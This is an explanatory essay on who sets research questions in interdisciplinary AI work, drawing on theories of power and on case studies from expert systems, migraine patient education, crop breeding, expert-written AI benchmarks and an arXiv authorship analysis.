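# Power in interdisciplinary AI research: who sets the research questions

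## What power over a research question is

Interdisciplinary AI research brings people who build AI systems together with people from other fields, such as medicine, linguistics, economics or mathematics. Companies, public agencies, charities and community organisations often also take part. An interdisciplinary collaboration here means any joint project whose members come from different disciplines and must combine their work, whether or not they all hold university posts.

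The partners seldom bring the same resources. A technology company may own the data and the computing power, or compute, that a project needs. A hospital has the records, and staff who know what the records leave out. A community organisation may have the trust of the people under study but almost no money. Such a difference is a power asymmetry when it lasts and affects what each partner can decide, block or walk away from.

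Power asymmetries affect pay, workload and credit. They can also affect the research question, which is harder to notice because readers of a finished paper see only the question that was chosen. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a project or field takes up and which are never considered. Problem formulation is the narrower step of turning a broad concern into a question that a project can answer, with a defined input, output and measure of success. For example, the concern "Farmers in this district cannot make a living" might become the problem "Predict the maize harvest from satellite images taken in June." Anyone who accepts that formulation also accepts the choice to study maize rather than beans, and harvest rather than income.

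### Disciplines and how they combine

Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys argue in *Logics of Interdisciplinarity* (2008; reprinted in part in Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall, *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research*, 2023) that a discipline is a changing collection of objects, problems, theories, texts, methods and institutions that people think worth fighting over and defending. They reject the idea that it is a body of agreed knowledge, and its members may not share methods or even a language. Theoretical and experimental particle physicists do quite different work, and physical and human geographers differ even more. The institutions matter a good deal for joint projects because researchers on these projects still depend on their home disciplines for jobs and promotion.

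The usual terms for combining disciplines date from a 1970 conference that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, co-sponsored. Klein (2017) traces their later history in *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity*. In multidisciplinary work, the disciplines contribute separately and remain unchanged, as in a book on one topic with a chapter from each field. Interdisciplinary work integrates them. Klein's example is a project that combined psychology and medicine in a single theory of how mental stress leads, through the body's reactions, to heart disease. Earlier studies had mostly correlated the disease with one stress factor or trait at a time. Transdisciplinary work goes beyond the disciplines. At the conference, the term meant an overarching framework, such as anthropology understood as the science of humans. From the late 1980s, Swiss and German environmental researchers used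 it for research that starts from a problem in everyday life and produces knowledge jointly with people outside the university.

Klein does not think these labels are neutral. People use them to claim authority and resources, and to rank some kinds of research above others. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys found the definitions of little analytical use and used "interdisciplinary" for the whole range, which is also simplest for a reader new to the subject. The labels describe how far knowledge merges but not who chose the question. A team can fully integrate its methods to answer a question that one partner fixed before the others joined.

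### Three ways of holding power

The clearest account of power over a question comes from a debate in the 1950s and 1960s, when sociologists and political scientists disagreed about whether a small elite ran American cities. *Power* (Lukes, 2005), first published in 1974, sorts the positions into three views, each wider than the one before.

Under the narrowest definition, from the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To find out who had power in New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl studied decisions about urban renewal, schools and party nominations, worked out who had proposed or vetoed what, and counted each person's successes and defeats. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite governed. The equivalent in research would be a meeting where the doctors want a system to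 predict pain, the engineers want it to predict length of stay in hospital, and the engineers win. Disputes like that are recorded in minutes, which makes this the easiest kind of power to study.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that Dahl's method covers only matters that reach a decision. A group also has power if it can keep a matter from being decided. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this nondecision-making, in which people limit decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In research, this probably happens mostly through procedures. If a funder's application form has no budget heading for interviews, few applicants will propose any, and committees will rarely have to reject them.

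In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz also argue that nobody possesses power in the way people possess wealth. They imagine a sentry who points a gun at a stranger and orders him to halt. If the stranger stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference. If he runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force but has failed to get compliance. The sentry has power only over someone who does not want to stop, understands the threat, believes it, and cares more about what he would lose by disobeying than about what he gives up by stopping. Similarly, a company with enormous data centres has strong power over a linguist whose next job depends on results that no university machine can produce, but none over a linguist who has no use for its compute.

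They also take a warning about records of success from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills it already likes, all of them will pass, but that record is no evidence of his power over Congress. Similarly, when a funder approves every proposal from a research group, the group may be persuasive, or it may have learned not to propose what the funder would reject.

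Bachrach and Baratz still required a conflict, open or covert, that an observer could find. Without one, they said, a researcher has to assume that consensus is genuine. Lukes questions this assumption because power may also shape people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their position and form no grievance. For example, a young sociologist who has learned that only scores count as findings may never propose the study she would once have wanted to do, even if nobody stops her.

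This is the most interesting of the three views and the hardest to prove. The political scientist Nelson Polsby complained that an analyst who is free to assign "real" interests to other people can explain away any disagreement as false consciousness. James Scott, who studied peasants and slaves, argued that dominated people nearly always resist, often in secret, so their consent is less real than it looks. Lukes defends the view against Scott but concedes that his 1974 definition was a mistake. It said that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests, but power is a capacity that may go unused, and the powerful sometimes advance other people's interests. He also admits that he treated each party's interests as a single thing, when people have several interests that conflict. In a collaboration, a doctor who adopts a company's question may gain a publication she wants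 and lose the study she cared about most. So a claim that power shaped a partner's wishes needs evidence, such as what the partner asked for before the project began, or what similar people ask for when someone else funds the work.

### Three modes of collaboration

Barry, Born and Weszkalnys examined how such differences become working arrangements. Over eighteen months they studied ten cases in three fields: environmental and climate research, art–science projects, and ethnography in the IT industry, where researchers closely observe how people use technology. Most earlier writing had assumed that interdisciplinary work joins disciplines on fairly equal terms. The three researchers kept this as one mode and proposed two more.

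The familiar mode of interdisciplinary research is integrative synthesis, which merges disciplines on roughly equal terms. Climate research at least aims for this. Social scientists contribute an account of society and the economy, natural scientists contribute an account of the climate, and a mathematical model links the two. Synthesis can also close off questions if the model grows ever more universal.

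In the subordination-service mode, one discipline supplies a service to another that has already set the question. For example, social scientists accept the natural scientists' definition of an environmental problem and look for ways to get people to act on it, or artists make science attractive to the public. The service discipline covers what the master discipline lacks, usually something called "society" or "the public", and the master discipline can carry on much as before.

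The agonistic-antagonistic mode starts from disagreement with the assumptions of existing disciplines. Some ethnographers in IT, for example, disputed engineers' narrowly technical idea of what a device is and how people use it, and were just as unhappy with how sociologists studied technology. This kind of collaboration aims to change the disciplines' ideas of what they are studying.

These are ideal types, and more than one can turn up in the same field. They also do not map one-to-one onto the types of collaboration in Klein's scheme:

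| Mode | Multidisciplinary | Interdisciplinary | Transdisciplinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative-synthesis | no | yes | no |
| Subordination-service | yes | yes | no |
| Agonistic-antagonistic | no | yes | yes |

A project that is interdisciplinary in the strict sense can run in any of the three modes, so you can't tell who is in charge from the word "interdisciplinary" on the grant application.

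Which partner serves the other varies by project, and general prestige does not settle it. In some art–science projects, the scientists worked for the artists, lending equipment and expertise to a mainly artistic plan. In the IT industry, engineers sometimes served the ethnographers.

### The ideal of fair exchange

Much advice on interdisciplinary work recommends reciprocity, in which each side gives and gains, and everyone's knowledge counts equally. In *Against Reciprocity*, a chapter of their 2015 book on collaboration between social scientists and neuroscientists, Felicity Callard and Des Fitzgerald argue against this ideal because talk of fair exchange hides differences in money and prestige between the people exchanging. A sociologist who joins a well-funded brain-imaging project as a nominal equal still depends on other people's grant and scanner. If good manners require everyone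 to speak as though this did not matter, it becomes difficult to bring up the money, and Bachrach and Baratz would recognise the result as a nondecision. Callard and Fitzgerald do not accuse natural scientists of being especially hungry for power, and they think life scientists rarely, if ever, endorse the inequality openly.

Some evidence still supports the ideal of shared leadership. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 self-reports of who did what on scientific papers to calculate the share of each team that played a leading role, then estimated that share for more than 16 million other papers. Teams with few leaders and many supporters produced less novelty and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers gathered more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. The pattern held when the same person worked on different teams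 of the same size, so better scientists choosing flatter teams does not fully explain it.

It is less clear how far this applies to collaborations between disciplines, because a team of ten computer scientists who share the lead counts as flat, and so does a team of five computer scientists and five nurses who share it. It is still a reason to want shared leadership, and a norm of equality at least gives a junior partner something to appeal to. But Callard and Fitzgerald's objection still holds, because a team that is called flat may be unequal in practice.

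### One project, seen closely

*‘They think we are delaying their outputs’. The challenges of interdisciplinary research* (2023) examines power in a crop-improvement programme that USAID, the US government's aid agency, funded and Cornell University led, with research centres in Africa, Central America and the Caribbean. USAID required the teams to include social scientists to find out which traits different farmers, including women, want in a crop. The study used 53 questionnaires and interviews with 32 project members. It sorted the results with a framework that builds on Lukes and divides power into visible, hidden and invisible kinds.

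Visible power came from holding leadership posts. Biophysical scientists, such as plant breeders and agronomists, made up eight of the twelve thematic area leaders and seven of the eight principal investigators at the four regional centres.

Less visible factors also shaped the research. One social scientist joined the writing of a proposal only after its leader had settled the main breeding ideas. Breeders largely drew up the budgets, and one said that crop improvement received more money because it was the more important objective. Because the grant ran for three years and crops grow in seasons, the breeders had to start at once, but asking farmers what they want takes months. The answers came late, which frustrated the breeders and made the social scientists look like the cause of the delay. Yield remained the broad goal, and one breeder described nutrition and gender as "small, small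 objectives" under it.

As for the invisible kind, one social scientist defined interdisciplinary work as "social scientists working with real scientists".

The farmers' wishes arrived too late without anyone having to overrule the farmers or the social scientists. Plant biology sets the growing season, but people decided to make the grant three years long and to begin breeding and interviewing on the same day. The breeders were also constrained, because their own institutes judge them mainly by the number of varieties they release.

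The evidence is limited because it consists largely of members' feelings and memories, gathered at a distance by two outsiders, and because USAID paid for both the study and the programme. No comparison project gave social scientists control of the budget, so we can't tell whether that would have led to different crops. Some members also described the programme as unusually free. Researchers at the national institutes said they could set their own priorities, and junior scientists, often women, built collaborations across the divide without waiting for permission.

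### Five decisions

The grant, the proposal, the schedule and the measure of success each gave the breeders some power. We can compare projects as different as a hospital study and a test of mathematical ability by asking who made each of the same five decisions and who could have refused.

1. Funding: who pays, and for what kind of work.
2. Problem formulation: who turns the concern into a question with an input, an output and a measure of success.
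3. Access to data and compute: who holds them, and on what terms others may use them.
4. Measure of success: which result counts as a good one, and who picks the test.
5. Publication and credit: who may publish, who can hold a result back, and whose names appear.

They do not always come in this order. A funder can write the measure of success into its call for proposals before a team exists to discuss it.

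An invented example shows how a question changes as it passes through them. At a clinic, patients miss about 150 of every 1,000 appointments, and the nurses want to know why. They suspect the bus timetable and letters that some patients cannot read. The manager takes the question to an AI team at the local university.

The team has a grant for machine learning in health care, which pays for a programmer and compute but not for an interviewer. The question is still why patients miss appointments when the team asks to see the clinic's data. The records give each patient's age, address, appointment time and past attendance, but not the reason for any absence. So the team suggests asking how likely a given patient is to miss a given appointment, which it can estimate from the records. Everyone at the meeting thinks this is a sensible place to start. This step, called problem formulation, changes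 the question from why patients miss appointments to which patients will miss them. The grant and the records had made the change likely, but until that meeting the clinic could still have insisted on the old question or gone elsewhere.

Later decisions make the change harder to reverse. The clinic hands over its records, and the system runs on university machines that the nurses cannot use. The team measures success by how many missed appointments the system predicts. Out of 1,000 appointments, it flags the 150 riskiest, and patients miss 90 of those. The best single predictor is a previous missed appointment. The clinic now knows which appointments patients are likely to miss, but it has learned nothing more about the buses. The paper appears in a computing journal, with the nurses in the acknowledgements, and the next clinic with the same problem reads it and asks for a prediction system.

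In Dahl's view, nobody exercised power, because nobody lost an argument. Bachrach and Baratz would point to the interviews, which never came up because there was no money for them. If a nurse says a year later that missed appointments are a prediction problem, that might be the kind of power Lukes describes, though she may just have changed her mind. The prediction is useful, because a receptionist can phone 150 patients but not 1,000. The manager saw only one question. If the manager had seen both, with the cost of each, and picked the second, Bachrach and Baratz would call it authority, because the clinic would have agreed for its own reasons.

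## Domain experts as suppliers of knowledge and data

The nurses in the clinic example were domain experts, people who know the field in which an AI system will work. AI teams have relied on such people for half a century. What the teams want from them has shifted from rules to data to grading schemes, but the experts' influence over the research question has changed much less.

### Getting rules out of specialists

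An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field, using facts and rules that people have written down. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) cite it as a well-known example of systems that concentrate on a single task and often don't indicate the limits of their knowledge.

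In *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of a 1984 book, MYCIN's developers explained how they got the program's rules. In an earlier chemistry program, DENDRAL, they had written the atomic weight of carbon into the code, so a programmer had to edit the code whenever a new element turned up. They solved this by storing facts separately from the code. Getting the facts out of people was still slow, and the developers called it a bottleneck. The knowledge engineer's job was to relieve it.

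The engineer and the specialist began by naming the relevant concepts and working out how they were related. The specialist then told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes and reran old cases to check for new errors. If there were any, the two discussed them and returned to revising the rules. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and they revised the rules again. They stopped once a substantial number of cases had run without problems.

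Under one rule, if a blood culture contained gram-negative, rod-shaped bacteria that live without oxygen, and they had probably entered through the gut, then they were probably bacteroides. The program prompted the user to rate how certain this was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9.

The specialist had a good deal of power inside the loop, because the work continued until the specialist had no more complaints. But the loop started only after the two had settled what the problem was and what form an answer could take. By then, a specialist could easily dispute the 9 but would have found it much harder to say that doctors needed help with something other than choosing antibiotics.

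The developers had hoped that specialists could write rules without looking at the rest of the program, but this turned out to be wrong. A rating of 9 for the strength of evidence means little by itself, so some specialists wanted to see similar rules first, to check that the new evidence was stronger than in one rule and weaker than in another. Sometimes they also had to know how the program would use the rule. The developers spent considerable time trying to understand how the specialists saw diagnosis as a whole, so the exchange involved more than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

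Others in the field had doubts about the whole method. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that it assumes the knowledge already exists and that an available expert can put it into words. They could not strictly justify either assumption in their own work on chip design, where people were still devising the methods. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the techniques, found that system builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

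### An anthropologist in the laboratory

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories, and she did some of this work in collaboration with engineers. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) lists pitfalls in how engineers interviewed experts and thought about the task. She wrote it with Bruce Buchanan, one of the researchers behind DENDRAL and MYCIN.

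Forsythe found that the engineers thought of knowledge as something an expert has and a novice lacks. They assumed it was conscious, held in one person's head, made up of general rules and equally valid everywhere. An engineer who believes all this will interview one expert and treat the answers as the knowledge of the whole field. Roy writes in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay on Forsythe for an MIT course on the history of computing, that most systems did use a single expert. Anthropologists assume that people cannot say everything they know, so they watch people at work and compare what they do with what they say. For example, a doctor who says she relies on test results may also rely on how the patient walked into the room.

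Expert systems often failed abruptly just outside their narrow field, which engineers called falling off the knowledge cliff. The engineers saw this as a technical problem. Forsythe thought it came partly from what they had left out, and she noticed that they also left things out of their descriptions of their own work.

Roy objects that Forsythe studied an unrepresentative corner of AI. Other researchers wrote openly that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and has to omit something. Roy argues that the engineers thought of knowledge as rules because their programs could hold only rules. That may well explain the belief, but it does not help the specialist much, because the engineer still cannot use a specialist's story about a difficult patient.

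### What migraine patients wanted to know

Forsythe later joined a team at the University of Pittsburgh building a computer system to explain migraine to patients. The other members included Buchanan, the computer scientist Johanna Moore, the learning researcher Stellan Ohlsson and the neurologist Gordon Banks. The US National Library of Medicine supported the work.

Moore had already developed a method for generating explanations in English for a program that advised people on programming style. *Educating Migraine Patients Through On-Line Generation of Medical Explanations* (Moore and Ohlsson, 1992) describes applying the method to migraine, which Moore and Ohlsson took as evidence that it was general. The stated aim was to give patients access to the doctor's knowledge without using the doctor's time. The first prototype covered about 400 concepts and could describe a treatment or drug,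 describe one of its properties, or compare two of them. A patient could learn how a drug that prevents attacks differs from one that stops them, but she could not ask whether she was dying.

The team at first assumed that patients always want to know the physiological mechanism of their disease and that doctors spend some of their time explaining it. By 1992 it had dropped both assumptions because of its fieldwork. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) reports the full results. The fieldworkers spent 70 hours observing 78 patients, 29 of them with headaches, at seven neurology-related sites. They also interviewed twelve migraine sufferers away from the clinic, for about an hour each.

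Neurologists had told the team that patients most needed textbook information about the physiology of migraine and about the drugs and their side effects. They had also said that patients would know little about their condition. Patients in fact knew a great deal, though it was knowledge of their own attacks and what set them off. The team concluded that their concerns came roughly in this order:

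1. Is this something serious, such as a stroke or a brain tumour?
2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life?
3. What will I have to do about it, and will I still be able to work and drive?
4. Why is this happening to me?
5. What is a migraine, and how does my drug work?

The neurologists' first choice ranked last. Patients often told the interviewers they were afraid of dying from the condition, but they tended not to tell their doctors. Some knew they had survived every attack so far but still thought, during a bad one, that this one might kill them.

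Because of these findings, the team gave up its plan for a conventional tutoring program and compiled a list of 166 things patients had wanted to know, which supplied questions for the menus. It also had the program tell every user early on that migraine is very rarely life-threatening. Of the sixteen people with headaches who tried the system, fifteen said the information was useful, twelve had learned something they would not have asked a doctor about, and only nine thought it would help them manage their headaches. As Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge, this was a small test of what people thought of the program. It had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's health.

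On this account, the fieldwork brought patients' questions into a project that had started without them. Forsythe's *New Bottles, Old Wine*, published a year later, was harsher. According to the physician Tom Ferguson's summary in *Necessary Reading* (2002), the interviews suggested that many of the women's migraines might be connected with domestic violence, and the system builders excluded that possibility. The team had two physicians from the migraine clinic but no nurses, although nurses saw more of the patients and had more experience teaching them. Four of the members who were not physicians had migraines. They told Forsythe privately about their pain and fear and how little relief medicine gave them, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and let two physicians who had never had a migraine speak for all patients.

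The two accounts are compatible, because the fieldwork changed which questions the program would answer but not the decision to treat the problem as patients' lack of information. Buchanan and colleagues cite research in which doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions in 21 recorded medical conversations. That finding could prompt someone to ask why doctors leave patients so little room to speak. The team ruled out trying to change this, writing "We are not attempting to change the behavior of health-care providers", and considered longer appointments unrealistic in the American health system. It may have been right about that, and a neurology clinic probably wouldn't have welcomed a project about how its doctors talk to patients. But because the project took the doctors' behaviour as fixed, it could only try to change the patients.

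Domestic violence fitted the program badly for a similar reason. The program explained a diagnosis and a prescription that the doctor had already entered. It could list "emotional stress" as a trigger, and a woman with a violent husband could presumably have reported that, but the explanation would still have been about migraine and her drugs.

Lukes's third view of power does not easily explain the four members' silence, because they knew they had a grievance. Their silence is closer to James Scott's picture of people who disagree in private and comply in public. Nobody seems to have told them to keep quiet. They had joined the project as computer scientists or other professionals, and their personal experience of headaches did not count as a qualification there.

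### From rules to data

Machine learning changed what AI teams needed from experts. A program now finds patterns in many examples, such as X-rays with a diagnosis attached, so nobody has to write the rules. In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's developers had already written that learning from records, such as those of hospital patients, might automate much of the work. Specialists had their best chance to affect the question when the team was agreeing on concepts, and the developers wrote that a team might even skip this stage if the terms in the records were good enough.

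*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on 68 interviews with developers building AI for places where money and equipment are scarce. The developers treated domain experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts' work habits, described them as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

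Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan use the term "deskilling" for organising skilled work so that the skill no longer counts. Suppose a village health worker knows that young women answer differently when a mother-in-law is in the room, but her job is to fill in forty identical forms a day. Her knowledge never reaches the dataset because the form has no space for it. If she comes back another day to avoid the problem, she falls behind her quota and looks lazy. A developer who sees only the missing forms will probably tighten supervision and leave the form as it is.

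Some of the developers' complaints may have been justified. The interviews were with developers, so they are better evidence of how developers think about field staff than of how the field staff worked. Even so, a developer who thinks of someone as a faulty instrument is unlikely to ask that person whether the project is measuring the right thing. Non-profit staff who supply data to AI projects can end up in the same position.

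For *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) searched a large computer science bibliography for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "expert knowledge", and kept 112 papers that described building all or part of a machine learning system. They recorded how each paper defined expertise, at which stage the experts contributed and what they did. Many papers did not define expertise, and few sought knowledge from anything other than formal education or a professional certificate. The experts' work, such as labelling data, tended to draw on what Díaz and Smith call textbook knowledge, discrete facts that a person can memorise and reproduce.

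The search covered only titles, so it missed papers that involved experts but didn't mention them there. If a doctor helped choose the question, for example, the paper's title might well be about the disease. The finding still fits the earlier evidence. The 1988 review had already criticized too much trust in textbooks, and the standard that Díaz and Smith found in most of the papers they examined would count the neurologists in Pittsburgh, but not the people with migraines, as experts on migraine.

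Who counts as an expert also affects what the data contain. Díaz and Smith cite research in which experts from different communities labelled the same hate speech dataset in significantly different ways. A team that picks one community's experts therefore partly decides, perhaps without noticing, what its system will treat as hate speech.

### Experts a project cannot do without

In companies, developers often have to ask domain experts for favours. One large international organisation set out to build a machine learning system that would select job candidates without human experts. The developers expected to find better criteria in the data than the human resources staff used. Researchers who followed the project for two years saw the developers exclude the staff's expertise, bring it back, and exclude it again. Working with the system made both groups reflect on the basis for their knowledge,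 and they ended with a practice that combined machine learning with the staff's expertise. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, describe this practice as the result of repeated cycles of mutual learning.

Narayanan and colleagues did fieldwork at a large fashion company over four years and compared two projects by the same group of AI developers. In one project, the developers got the knowledge they needed from colleagues in other departments, and in the other they failed. They could not order help from supply chain staff, shop managers and finance managers, who had their own bosses and their own work. People in such positions sometimes have good reason to keep their methods to themselves, since a tool that captures their expertise might replace them.

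Since the developers were the same, their skill does not explain the difference. Narayanan and colleagues point to three conditions that favoured success: jurisdictional clarity (it is clear whose job the task is), task centrality (the task is a main part of that job), and everyone who does the task doing it in much the same way. If a single office decides how many coats go to each shop, spends most of its day on this and follows one method, a developer knows whom to ask and can learn the method from a few people. If two hundred shop managers each move coats about when they have a spare moment, the developer has no obvious person to ask and must collect answers from all of them.

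These conditions suggest that whose knowledge gets into AI systems depends partly on how easy it is to collect. The easiest to collect comes from people with clear job titles and standard routines. People who do a task at the edge of their job, each in their own way, are harder to find and their knowledge is harder to summarise, so a system can leave them out even if nobody looks down on them. The nurses missing from the migraine team may be an example, although patient education was hardly at the edge of their work.

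In the two company studies, experts had real bargaining power over whether to cooperate and on what terms, but much less power over the research question. Management at the fashion company had set up the AI group to optimise internal processes, and the hiring project remained about selecting candidates. A recruiter who thought the organisation was losing its best people because of low pay could help improve the selection system or decline to, but neither choice would turn the project into a study of pay.

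### Should AI teams frame the question?

A respectable argument for leaving the choice of research questions to AI teams is that they know what can be built. This argument has four premises.

1. A project that takes on a question it cannot answer wastes money and everyone's time.
2. Whether AI can answer a question depends on the available data, methods and compute.
3. AI teams know more about these things than domain experts do.
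4. The people who know most about what can be built should choose the question.

The first premise is true, but a project can also waste money by answering a question that few people have. The first migraine prototype was a technical success and could compare two treatments within a second or two, but patients had more urgent concerns.

The second premise leaves out whether anyone will use the result. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it, so why do you not*, interviewed five AI practitioners and five doctoral scientists at a research centre that collected more data than anyone could process by hand. The centre had AI software for this, but many scientists were not using it. One described installing it as "absolute hell" for anyone who could not program. The practitioners had assumed that the scientists, or at least someone in each group, could use a command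 line. They also described the software in terms of its technical properties and hoped that scientists would find uses for it. Ten interviews at one centre are too few to establish how common this is, but they do show that whether software can be built and whether it will work in a particular setting are separate judgements, and the scientists knew more about the second.

The third premise is mostly right. In 1992 the migraine team knew that its program could not reliably interpret questions patients typed in their own words, so the team planned to use menus. The neurologists could not have told the team that. Current language models handle such questions easily, so a doctor who learned the limits of AI a few years ago is now wrong about them, and keeping up is close to a full-time job. Still, AI teams misjudge feasibility too. The developers of the hiring system thought they could do without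 the human resources staff. Teams also tend to consider a problem feasible when it suits a method they already have, as Moore's method for explaining programming style suited explanations of drugs.

The argument fails at the fourth premise. Knowing what is impossible is a good reason to have the power to rule questions out, but it does not help anyone choose among the questions that remain. Similarly, a structural engineer cannot work out whether a town needs a school or a library from knowing which roofs will stand up.

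In practice, rejecting research questions can be much the same as choosing them. If an AI team rejects nine of a hospital's ten ideas, it has chosen the tenth. The problem is worse when the hospital can't check the team's reasons. One remedy is for the team to say what is missing. For example, if it says only that it can't find out why patients miss appointments, the discussion ends there. If it adds that sixty interviews would probably provide what the records lack, the hospital can decide whether the interviews are worth the money.

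The neurologists in Pittsburgh were as wrong as the computer scientists about what patients wanted, and more confident because they met patients every day. If they had led the project from the start, they might well have built the same tutoring program, so these findings don't mean that specialists should frame the question instead. Time spent with the people who had the problem improved the design, but this work is slow. The crop-improvement programme in the previous section had the same kind of inquiry under way, and its answers came too late to affect the breeding. If the question is to come from patients or farmers, the project has to pay for that stage before building starts, and the funder usually has to agree to it.

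### Professionals who write tasks and grading rules

By 2025 and 2026, AI companies were also paying doctors, lawyers, bankers, engineers and other professionals, by the hour or by the task, to write problems for language models and rules for grading the answers. The companies often pay them through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI, and use the material to train models as well as to test them.

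OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 and published its methods. The test measures how well language models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote the grading rules, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A rule might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for leaving out a warning about a drug. A language model then checks each response against the rules and adds up the points. Specialists also wrote down conditions and gave each a number for MYCIN, about fifty years earlier, but those numbers represented certainty rather than importance.

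The physicians, not programmers, made serious medical judgements, such as whether a cautious answer beats a complete one and how bad it is to leave out a warning. But OpenAI had decided to measure the quality of a chatbot's replies. A physician who believed that her patients needed a clinic within walking distance could reward a reply that told them to see a doctor, though she could not use the scoring rules to record that there was no doctor to see.

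In GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a human's without knowing which was which. The professionals therefore largely decided what the tasks contained and judged the quality of the results, but OpenAI chose the 44 occupations. It started with the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product and selected the occupations in each that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. These criteria made poorly paid care work and unpaid work unlikely to be included, however much a better tool might help.

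The tasks also come fully specified, with the necessary instructions and files. OpenAI acknowledges this as a limitation, because professionals often have to work out what the task is before they can start. For example, an accountant asked for a cash-flow forecast may find that the client really needs to close a shop. In terms of the five decisions, the test covers only what happens after problem formulation, because the experts formulated the problems when they wrote the tasks.

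Paid experts can refuse the work, but the pay may be good enough that few want to. Refusal also harms the company less than it once would have. An expert-system project that relied on one specialist lost most of its knowledge if that person left, and the shop managers at the fashion company could delay a project by being busy. A company that has hired 262 physicians can lose one without changing its plans. The position is better for professionals with rare skills, such as the mathematicians whom companies have paid to write problems that the best models cannot yet solve.

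## Social scientists in research on AI's effects on people

Psychologists, sociologists and economists study human behaviour, which is the subject of research on whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier or whether a hiring program is unfair to women. This expertise gives them a different claim to a say in the research from that of doctors, recruiters and lawyers, who know the fields in which people use AI. But social scientists mostly do not lead such work in technical AI research, and their share of it has fallen over the past decade.

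### Who writes about society in AI papers

In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 arXiv papers from 2014 to 2024 in four subject areas: AI, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review.

The researchers labeled each author by field, based on their earlier publications. Authors with at least 90% of those publications in one broad group (computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities) got one label, and all others got two. A team counted as computer-science-only if every author had only the computer science and engineering label.

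Two assistants then read about 1,000 sentences and marked as societal those that mentioned an ethical value, such as privacy, or a public issue, such as misinformation. The researchers used these sentences to train a classifier, a program that labels sentences as societal or not, and ran it on the parts of each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion that they could extract. On test sentences it scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses societal sentences or flags others by mistake. The test used only about 200 sentences, and it was probably easier than the real task because roughly half the sample came from a search for words such as "fairness". When the researchers counted only sentences that the classifier rated as more likely to be societal, mixed teams' papers still had more societal content.

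Because a paper can mention society in passing, a language model also wrote each paper's main research question from its title and abstract. The classifier classified about 12% of these questions as societal.

Societal questions appeared in 35% of papers by teams that included a social scientist or humanities scholar but nobody from medicine or the natural sciences, compared with 8% of papers by computer scientists alone. The corresponding shares of societal sentences were 20.9% and 7.8%. This gap of 13 percentage points shrank to 5.6 after Markus and colleagues allowed for each paper's year, subject area, team size and length. Much of the gap therefore reflects what these teams worked on and when, though a social scientist may be why a team chose its subject area.

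The picture changes if we ask who wrote most of the societal sentences in a given year:

| Team | Share in 2014 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars, none from natural sciences or medicine | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| All other mixed teams | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. It hardly changed, so computer scientists working alone gained almost exactly what teams with social scientists lost.

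Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote most of the papers throughout. Neither their share of papers nor the overall level of societal content showed a clear trend. If both were roughly constant, the societal content of these teams' papers must have increased, perhaps by nearly half. Teams with social scientists also became a smaller part of the field.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that social scientists are doing less work. If the total had grown tenfold, 3.8% of the new total would be more than 25.7% of the old one. The table's last row also includes some social scientists, since it covers teams such as a sociologist, a doctor and a programmer. Much social research on AI appears in journals and never on arXiv. Markus and colleagues chose arXiv because the people who build AI systems post their work there, so the decline concerns social scientists' place in technical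 research, not the total amount of social research on AI.

### Gain, loss or both

Markus and colleagues suggest three explanations for the shift but do not test them. Conferences and funders may have persuaded computer scientists to think about consequences by asking for statements of social impact, running workshops and making some grants depend on an ethics review. The field may have moved from inventing methods to applying them, especially now that a single language model can do many jobs. The shift may also partly reflect the growth of computational social science, which uses large datasets and programs to study society. Markus and colleagues would count a political scientist with 19 computing papers out of 20 as a computer scientist.

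The move to applications probably explains a good deal, because the classifier labels sentences by topic. The assistants' instructions counted a sentence as societal even if it just described using political tweets as data or said that programs for detecting hate speech were not yet robust enough for practical use. Earlier studies that Markus and colleagues cite found that authors often skipped impact statements or wrote very little, and tended to stress the benefits.

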